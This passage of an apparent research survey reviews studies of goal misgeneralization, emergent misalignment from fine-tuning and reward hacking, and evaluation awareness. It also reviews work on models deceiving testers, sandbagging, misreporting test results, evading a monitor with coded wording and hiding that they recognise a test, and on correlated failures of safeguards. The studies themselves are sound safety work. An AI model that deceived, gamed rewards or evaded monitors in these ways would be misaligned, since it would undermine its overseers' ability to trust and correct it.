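| After a failure | Retrain on the new cases | Reveal which other ambiguities remain |

Training on varied data has the best record, but it works only if the developer knows what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants when its user wants to see friends, and keeps doing so during the pandemic, when she would rather meet by video. A sensible developer in 2019 would not have added a pandemic to the training data. Every dataset holds many such conditions constant, such as the absence of a major war or the supply of clean water.

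Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that keeps several possible goals under consideration. It compared images from the new CoinRun levels with the original training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's answer, it pursued a compromise between the goals and got the coin in 65.42%. The paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, and the researchers' company owns the method, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method also needs images of the new conditions, so it can't help until somebody has encountered them.

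An agent could also ask a supervisor for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested several ways of deciding when a CoinRun agent should ask. Help consistently improved the agent's results, but the methods that relied on its internal state made it ask only after it had gone wrong. This is understandable if the agent's goal is to move to the right, because a misplaced coin then gives it no reason for doubt.

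Trinh and Nguyen also found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That limits what interpretability could do here. An inspector who searched the network for its response to coins would find nothing, and would have to realize that the absence was the problem. (A model that deliberately conceals its goal is a different and harder case.)

### Emergent misalignment in language models

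More recent research has found that language models can also learn much more from narrow training than developers intended. In the best-known case of this emergent misalignment, reported by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, training on insecure code affected answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews the later work, emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model may still refuse directly harmful requests.

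Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open-weight models. Even a very small add-on to the weights, the simplest kind developers use for fine-tuning, was enough to cause it.

The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, hoping to teach the narrow task without the wider damage. None of the good runs combined better general behavior with equal or better performance on the task. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could also help predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. The narrow dataset triggers the failure, but how badly the model answers each question seems to depend partly on its earlier training.

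In these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. Reward hacking can have a similar effect without anyone choosing bad examples. A team at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models became misaligned more generally after they learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning on coding tasks in the company's own training environments. Such a hack might pass the automatic tests without solving the problem.

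Outsiders can't easily repeat an experiment that uses a company's private training environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied the effect in a setting that others could use. They published code and trained models with their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The "some" in the title suggests a weaker or less consistent result than Anthropic's.

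*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its reward, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to. The paper also tests two remedies. The first, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. These models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. The prompt seems to change what the hacking implies, so a model can learn to exploit these tests without learning to behave badly in general.

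The second remedy puts the same message in training documents. The model then said that hacking was compatible with good behavior, even under hostile questioning and in debate. But as the paper's title says, this did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. The same idea helped when it was in the prompt during reinforcement learning and failed when the model had learned it from documents. A map that listed both remedies under post-training would hide that difference.

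Good results on a standard test also don't rule out misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model might then behave well on the usual questions and badly on ones that resemble its fine-tuning data. Similarly, testing a CoinRun agent with the coin in its usual place would not reveal that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

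### The same phenomenon or a relative?

Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in its mechanism. The insecure code examples fit at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", just as the game levels fit both "find the coin" and "go right". The model remains capable, and the unintended lesson shows up in situations training didn't cover.

Reward hacking fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less well, because the definition requires correct feedback, and a reward that a model can earn by cheating isn't correct. The hacking is an ordinary case of a wrongly specified reward. The model's later behavior on unrelated questions looks more like misgeneralization, since no reward encouraged it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in one system, when a developer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system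 then generalizes badly from it.

Identifying the goal is also hard. Shah and colleagues look for a nontrivial task that the system performs nearly perfectly in the new situation, such as running to the end of a level. A language model that gives malicious answers to some questions and normal answers to others may have no single goal that it pursues so well. It might have learned something looser, such as a tendency to play an unpleasant character.

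The two are probably best described as related problems. In both, the training data is ambiguous, so a developer should ask what else the model could have learned from it. But their differences affect the remedy. Inoculation prompting may stop the misbehavior from spreading, but the model still cheats on its tests, and only a better reward would fix that.

### Where the maps put it

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no heading for goal misgeneralization or emergent misalignment and spreads the relevant research over several chapters. It puts reward hacking under specification, which is the right place for a flawed reward. It puts tests in unfamiliar conditions under verification, and research on how models acquire behaviors from their training data under design. The chapter on control lists "generalized misalignment" among possible early warnings of losing control over AI.

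Each placement is reasonable, but only a reader who already knows the pieces belong together would connect them. They may lack a common heading partly because of how the document defines alignment. According to the document, scientists still don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice research aims to make AI *behave* as intended. By that standard, the CoinRun agent counts as aligned as long as the coin stays where it was during training.

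The pipeline surveys are less suited to the problem because they focus on attackers. Wang and colleagues' discussion of fine-tuning data safety concentrates on people who plant malicious instructions in the data. It would cover insecure code that an attacker had added, but not insecure code that a developer had carelessly collected from public repositories. None of the four surveys has a stage for goal misgeneralization, and it's hard to see which stage they could have chosen.

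### Sorting interventions and sorting failures

Someone who maps research by stage could reply that the map is meant to list things people can do, which happen at particular times, so it doesn't need a category for every kind of failure.

This reply works well for engineers and newcomers who want to know which methods fit the stage they work on, and for safeguards such as narrow permissions, which help whatever caused the problem.

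The reply fails when somebody uses the map to look for gaps. The table of interventions has an entry for goal misgeneralization at every stage, so the map would look complete. But the interventions depend on information passing between stages. The people who build the CoinRun levels know that the coin is always on the right, and the people who design the tests need to know it too. If nobody tells them, both teams can do their work well and the agent will still run past the coin. Neither a list of data methods nor a list of testing methods would include this communication between teams.

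Sorting by stage also fails when a developer has to choose a repair. Improving the human feedback fits under post-training, but it would help InstructGPT only if the raters had preferred the harmful answer. If the training had lacked harmful questions, better ratings of answers to harmless ones would still leave the intended goal ambiguous.

A second index, organized by kind of failure, would help. Each entry would list the possible interventions at every stage and the information each intervention needs from earlier stages. The Singapore Consensus's index by policy area can't serve this purpose, because goal misgeneralization could contribute to problems in several of the areas. The entry for goal misgeneralization would begin with a record of what stayed constant in the training data, which testers could use to decide what to change in their tests.

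## Deception and evaluation awareness

Anyone who moved the coin could see the CoinRun agent run past it and tell that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A model that deceives its developers is harder to catch, since it may behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test. Deception here means causing others to believe something that the model represents as false, in a way that serves some objective. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, makes deceiving the testers much easier.

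### Errors, lies and strategic deception

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that a program passed all its tests when two failed. The agent may have misread the results. It may have read them correctly but reported them falsely. Or it may have reported them falsely so that the user would approve the program without looking further. The user sees the same sentence in every case, but each explanation needs different evidence.

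| Claim about the agent | Evidence for it | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It made a false statement | The test results | – |
| It was dishonest | A sign that it represented the tests as failed, such as a correct answer when someone asks in a neutral setting | The prompt changed what it took to be true |
| It deceived strategically | Its story changes when the user's beliefs or power to act change | It is playing a part that the prompt suggested |

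In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind ask how to test a deception detector, a method that would raise an alarm when a model deceives people. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. A test needs examples that are clearly deceptive and examples that are clearly honest. They conclude that the field lacks such examples, because labeling a case as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

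Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door open. A poker player who bluffs acts on what he expects his opponent to believe, and they reserve "strategic" for behavior like his. A model would reach that level if it deliberately did badly on a test because it reasoned that a low score would get it deployed.

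A researcher could test whether the coding agent lies to win approval or reports success out of habit by telling it that the user will rerun the tests whatever it reports. An agent that lies to win approval then has little reason to lie, while one with a habit of reporting success will carry on. Similarly, if the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, it is probably following a habit.

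Some results stay ambiguous without this kind of follow-up. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing disfavored applicants in more critical language. It could have planned this concealment, or training could have given it a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training task was so narrow. The distinction matters to the developer because a reflex would probably stay within loan applications, while a general ability to plan concealment might not.

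*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known experiment on whether safety training removes planted behavior. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and the behavior survived safety training. This was an early warning that a model can look safe after post-training when it isn't. But Smith and colleagues point to later work suggesting that such a model may be responding to its trigger by reflex, in which case its behavior is closer to an ordinary backdoor than to strategic deception.

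Dishonesty is easier to establish than strategic deception, though doing so can still be difficult. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, compares the beliefs a model states with what it asserts under pressure. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can apparently change what the model takes to be true, so a contradiction between the two answers might reflect a changed belief rather than dishonesty.

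### Contrived tests and role-play

Some researchers think the evidence for AI deception is much weaker than its reputation suggests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm for the ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it.

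Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found similar problems in well-known AI results. In one popular story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story usually omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. Another study reported that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, but those models had been instructed or trained to give wrong answers, which makes their sandbagging hard to distinguish from obedience.

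Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model's behavior often seems sinister largely because of the cover story. When researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps working, and readers find this sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better would waver in much the same way, they argue, and nobody would worry. They liken a model in a fictional scenario to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage.

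This criticism is stronger against claims about how often models would deceive people in ordinary use than against claims that they can. In one experiment, a model hid an insider trade from its manager. The researchers called this result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about its frequency. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that scheming is possible in principle, for three reasons: flawed rewards can produce unwanted goals, training data is full of human schemes, and models already set intermediate goals that nobody gave them. They accept some of the experimental evidence too, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

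Role-play can also do real harm, because an agent's tools may work on real computers. In the 2026 tests, Anthropic's models may have mistaken their targets for simulations, but the intrusions were real. Knowing whether a model "meant" to deceive helps predict what it will do next, but its intent matters much less to the person it has already harmed.

Smith and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception. They propose changing the scenario in small, controlled ways and observing how the model's actions change. This would supply the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues find missing. The two groups therefore disagree less about method than about how worried to be in the meantime.

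### What deception does to the other layers

Most failures don't distort the developer's measurements. If a content filter misses one harmful request in ten, the developer can test it on a thousand requests and count the misses. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about flattery. A developer can measure how often a model flatters its users and adjust training until the rate falls, but a model that deceives strategically might distort the measurement.

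Suppose a model is good at hacking but hides this whenever it recognizes a test. Because it scores low, the developer releases it with light filters and few restrictions on access. Post-training doesn't correct the hiding, because the model does nothing wrong while anyone is grading it. The developer then cites both the low score and the clean training record in the safety case, as if they were independent evidence. An outside auditor runs similar tests and agrees. This is a common-cause failure because one behavior has weakened all of these layers, without the model attacking any of them.

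A stage-based map would put the hacking skill under pretraining, the hiding perhaps under post-training, the misleading score under testing, and the damage under deployment. Goal misgeneralization is also spread across stages, but a developer can do a lot about it by passing information from one team to the next. That helps less when a model deceives its testers, because the information the teams pass along is false.

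Access control and other system-level safeguards don't directly depend on the model's honesty. But engineers decide how strong to make a sandbox partly based on estimates of what the model can do, so these safeguards could be too weak if the model hides a skill.

A model's written reasoning may reveal a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this reasoning a sound basis for labeling the behavior of current models, but perhaps not of future ones.

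### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates evaluation awareness into whether a model recognizes a test, whether it mentions this in its reasoning, and whether it behaves differently as a result. Any of these can change without the others.

Developers mostly measure the mentions, by having a second model read the reasoning and flag remarks about being in a test. This is cheap, but it can be badly misleading. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Claude models from Anthropic, using both this measure and a direct question after each interaction. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report the results:

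| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Awareness appeared to fall by almost four-fifths when measured by mentions alone, but it more than tripled by the other measure.

Asking the model afterward is also an imperfect measure, because the question may suggest a possibility the model had not considered while it worked. Summerfield and colleagues raise a related objection to a study in which models sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations. They point out that this ability doesn't show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself, just as a program can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

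Newer system cards are difficult to compare for the same reason. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always state it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the company reported far more stated awareness than in its earlier models. Sonnet 5 might recognize tests more often or just be more open about it. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness. It also objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims only that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

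Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes behavior. Research cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* links models' spontaneous mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which models that had learned how evaluations work scored as safer, even when they never mentioned a test. But they also cite a study in which adding or removing such mentions in the reasoning of open-weight models had small effects at most. In a third study they cite, researchers changed the models' internal sense of being in a test, and the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

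The last result complicates the argument about contrived scenarios. A model that recognizes an artificial setting might misbehave because the story seems to call for it, which would make the test exaggerate the danger, or it might behave unusually well, which would make the test understate it. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single adjustment can correct for both.

### How post-training changes what a test can measure

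In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested whether deliberative alignment reduces covert actions, which a model hides from the people overseeing it. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Smith and colleagues note that it did not eliminate scheming. The researchers also found that adding remarks about being in a test to the model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. A lower rate after such training could therefore mean that the model has become less inclined to scheme, better at noticing tests, or both.

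To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how each training step affects evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose intermediate versions are public. They compared the base model with three later versions: one after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, one after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final reasoning model. They did this at two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and also tested four other finished models.

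They began with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one had a framing such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt as a list of numbers, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, and averaged the 16 differences. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v. For any new prompt x that produces activity a(x), the score is

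s(x) = a(x) · v

A high score means that the model's activity resembles its activity in ordinary use, and a low score means that it resembles a test.

Then they checked whether the score could separate 100 real user requests from 100 questions in the MASK benchmark. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen test question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen user request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every finished model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer of the network. Reporting the best layer is generous, because some layers did worse than guessing.

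To measure mentions, they collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test), and the table gives the share that scored above 0.

| Version of Olmo 3 | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
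| After training on pairs of answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models already had the internal distinction. It became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed, while the mentions in the larger model kept rising. Some of that rise may come from the format, since the base model answered directly and the final model reasoned first. Also, nearly all the scores above 0 were the lowest nonzero score, given for weak or ambiguous signs.

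On individual questions, the internal score for how test-like a model's activity looked barely predicted whether the model mentioned being tested. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any of the six finished models, and in four of them it was no better than the correlation for a direction chosen at random.

Heidari and colleagues could still make models mention tests more often by pushing their internal activity toward the test-like side. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average rating by about 1.5 for the small Qwen model, 0.7 for the small Olmo and 0.2 for the large Olmo. The effect grew with every stage of training in the small Olmo, but in the large one the base model responded most, contrary to the description in the paper's abstract.

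The test questions and user requests also differed in topic, style and length, which may partly explain the score. Heidari and colleagues used MASK only as a source of questions and did not grade the answers for honesty, so their results show what the models registered and mentioned, but not whether any model deceived anyone.

Donnelly and colleagues created the situation that testers should worry about most, in which a model recognizes a test and its reasoning gives no hint of this. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The symbol gave them something to compare with the visible signs. On three standard benchmarks, the original model often remarked that it was looking at a test question:

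| Benchmark | Original model mentions a test question | Trained model mentions one | Trained model writes § |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 44.5% | 11.0% | 63.2% |

By the usual measure, training had at least halved the model's awareness. The symbol suggests that the model still recognized most of the tests.

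Donnelly and colleagues then looked for the missing signal inside the model. They tried ten probes similar to the one above, 22 ways of translating internal activity into words, and a separate model that answers questions about another model's activity. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping interpretability will soon make up for silent reasoning.

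The symbol is an imperfect guide, though. It appeared in 14.8% of ordinary conversations, some of which may have come from users who were testing the chatbot. In scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, it appeared 0.2% of the time, and only 0.4% even when the system prompt explicitly labeled them as an evaluation. The original model had mentioned being evaluated in 13.5% of its answers to those scenarios. The symbol therefore works worst on the tests that matter most for deception, and it may be responsible for some of the detectors' apparent failures.

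Even so, a testing team that sees fewer mentions in a new model version should find out what changed in post-training before reporting an improvement. Although post-training and testing are separate rows on a lifecycle map, here a change in post-training altered what testing could detect.

### Six sections of the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers nearly all of this research but spreads it across three of its four areas. No section clearly covers the tasks in the last two rows of the table.

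| Section | What it contributes | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 System evaluations | Tests that give fewer clues and are harder to game | A way to tell whether a model recognized the test |
| 1.4 Loss-of-control risk | Research on how often and why models undermine control | Assurance that a low rate isn't an effect of the test |
| 2.2.2 Truthfulness and honesty | A distinction between dishonesty and incompetence | A way to find out what the model represents as true |
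| 2.3.3 System behavior and cognition | Methods for finding signs of deception inside a model | Reliable examples of deception to check them against |
| 3.1 Monitoring and intervention | Research on keeping written reasoning faithful and readable | A record of how training has shaped that reasoning |
| 3.2 Highly capable systems | Ways for weaker or more trusted systems to oversee stronger ones | Evidence that the overseers themselves are honest |
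| No section | Deciding whether earlier test results still count after new post-training | Records from both the training and testing teams |
| No section | Telling strategic deception from role-play or a trained reflex | Controlled changes to the scenario, and knowledge of the training |

The Consensus comes closest to assigning the first of these tasks in two places. It recommends in section 1.1 that evaluators record which version of a system they tested, and it warns in section 3.1 that training on a monitor's output can degrade the monitor. Neither section makes anyone responsible for withdrawing an old result, so a developer could follow both and still cite a test from before the last round of post-training.

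The sections also depend on one another in ways the headings don't show. Section 2.2.2 defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the model internally "believes", and relies on interpretability for evidence of those beliefs. The definition therefore depends on tools whose practical value the drafters call unclear.

A funder might not notice this, because the index for governments omits the honesty and interpretability sections from its entry on loss of control. Someone who followed the index would pay for better tests and monitors, but not for research on how to tell whether a model represents its own statements as false.

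## Do the layers fail together?

A model that hides its abilities or has learned the wrong goal can weaken training, testing and monitoring at the same time. Extra safeguards help only to the extent that they fail in different situations. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincide.

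### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai asked which techniques for aligning AI would probably fail under the same conditions, and they knew of no earlier work dedicated to the question. They compared seven:

- Training on human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters prefer.
- Training on AI feedback (RLAIF) has a second model grade the answers, following rules that people wrote.
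- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. Circuit breaking is one version.
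- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue.
- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, trains those systems on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they chose seven that could affect many techniques. In the table, "yes" means they considered the technique vulnerable. An asterisk marks a cell where another passage in their paper gives a different answer.

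| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking no easier than doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
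| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

The first column covers the safety tax, the money or performance a developer gives up for safety. Weak-to-strong training, representation engineering and the two feedback methods have a low safety tax and fit into the usual way of building models. Debate needs long exchanges and a human judge, though an AI judge or a small amount of debate training might be enough. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

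Human feedback fails when models become very capable because raters can't assess work far beyond their own skill. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have trouble with sudden jumps in ability, which could leave the supervising model too far behind the one it supervises. Debate fails once the judge can no longer follow the argument, as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between humans. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of ability because it acts directly on the internal activity behind a behavior. In iterated amplification, the person who divides the tasks controls which skills the AI learns. It is uncertain whether Scientist AI would remain safe, because a very capable system might develop goals anyway, or people might misuse it.

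A model that becomes deceptive early could fake good behavior under either kind of feedback or under weak-to-strong training. It might also evade representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Mathematical results about idealized debates suggest that debate could expose the deception. Scientist AI shouldn't deceive anyone if deception requires goals.

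Collusion requires at least two AI systems, which rules it out for human feedback and representation engineering. A grader could collude with the model it grades, or two debaters could collude against their judge. It is unclear whether collusion applies to Scientist AI, because developers might use it to guard another AI that does have goals.

The only direct evidence in the emergent misalignment column concerns models trained on human feedback. Dung and Mai extend the result to AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate because they train models in a similar way. Representation engineering might suppress the internal patterns responsible, and the last two techniques avoid the usual pretraining.

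The first four techniques also depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. In the last column, every technique except Scientist AI relies on good behavior carrying over from training to new situations. The worry with representation engineering is that training might teach the model to deceive more effectively.

### Research priorities and their basis

Dung and Mai conclude that current methods are risky to rely on together. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. They recommend three lines of research:

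- Publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since companies that paid the high safety tax might fall behind. Scientist AI looks more tractable because it doesn't need people to label data.
- AI companies could work on adding debate to ordinary training and then apply representation engineering on top. Only dangerous generalization clearly affects both.
- Researchers in general should study how models generalize from alignment training, because that failure mode affects six of the seven techniques.

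They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes often deserves funding ahead of a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Developers could keep some techniques in reserve, for example in case models start to resist shutdown. If the safeguards turn out to fail together, companies should develop dangerous systems more cautiously.

This reasoning is sensible, but the cells record judgments rather than measured correlations, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The asterisks affect the first recommendation. They write that the AI systems in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, which would give the technique four failure modes instead of two. Representation engineering has two at most and is cheap, so it arguably belongs on the list of techniques with the fewest failure modes.

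Two techniques can also both be marked "yes" in a column for different reasons. A slow rise to superhuman ability would defeat human feedback but might leave weak-to-strong training intact, because each generation could still supervise the next. The column groups extreme gains in ability with sudden ones, so it exaggerates the overlap. The table misses other overlaps because it has no column for the failure mode. For example, harmless fine-tuning can weaken both circuit breaking and refusal training.

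The cost column differs from the others because a technique that costs too much won't be used at all. If companies refuse to build Scientist AI, they have only representation engineering left, even though the two have no "yes" in common and so look like an ideal pair.

The analysis leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which make up many of the layers on a typical map. Most importantly, "non-negligible" could mean a 1% or a 90% chance of failure, so nobody can calculate from the table how often two techniques would fail together.

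### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 0.1% of those requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that 2% of dangerous requests have something in common that defeats all three safeguards, such as a language that none of them handles well. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a little less than 10% of the other requests. Call that share q:

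0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q = 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

If the safeguards fail independently on those other requests, the share that gets past all three is

0.02 + 0.98q³ ≈ 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205

That is 2.05%, about twenty times the figure for independent safeguards. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one misses 10% in both cases.

The company might respond by buying a fourth safeguard that also misses 10%. How much this helps depends on whether the new safeguard has the same weakness as the other three.

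| Safeguards | Calculation | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1³ | 0.10% |
| Three with a shared weakness | 0.02 + 0.98q³ | 2.05% |
| Four with the same weakness | 0.02 + 0.98q⁴ | 2.00% |
| Three with the weakness, plus one independent | 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98q³) | 0.21% |

The company could buy a hundred safeguards with the shared weakness and still let through 2%.

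Reliability engineers have used models like this for decades. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, models the failure of two barriers this way, with one term for a common cause and another for the remaining independent failures. Two barriers might share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure, and even a small chance of a common-cause failure can account for most of the risk that both fail.

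The usual measure is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. In the example it is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment and treats 20% as a case of poor separation. With a beta factor of 10%, the three safeguards would still let through about 1.07%, and with 1% they would let through 0.20%, twice the figure if failures were independent.

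The beta factor assumes that a common cause defeats every component. Engineers can instead use alpha factors, which give the fraction of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Alpha factors are more realistic but need more data, and *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about joint failures.

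Nuclear engineers therefore use judgment too, but they turn it into numbers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one such method to digital control systems. An analyst grades eight features of a design from A to E, each grade has a fixed score, and the sum of the scores divided by 51,000 is the beta factor. The beta factor ranges from 0.001 for a design with all Es to 0.3 for one with all As, the worst grade. A similar method would make Dung and Mai's judgments easier to compare and correct, but AI researchers don't yet have the record of failures they would need to set the scores.

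### Measured dependence between AI safeguards

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Two studies from 2026 have started to measure that value.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested programs that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One applied 174 fixed pattern-matching rules to the text of an action. The others were AI judges, models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The test set had 560 actions that the checkers should have blocked.

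| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1.

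Yang also added a judge from another company, DeepSeek, but pairing it with any of the other judges was worth only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. This fits *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. As AI monitors improve, they may therefore become more alike in what they miss.

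A safeguard's score on its own also did not predict how much it added to the group. An extra set of rules cut the rule checker's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through, because the judges had already caught almost all the same cases.

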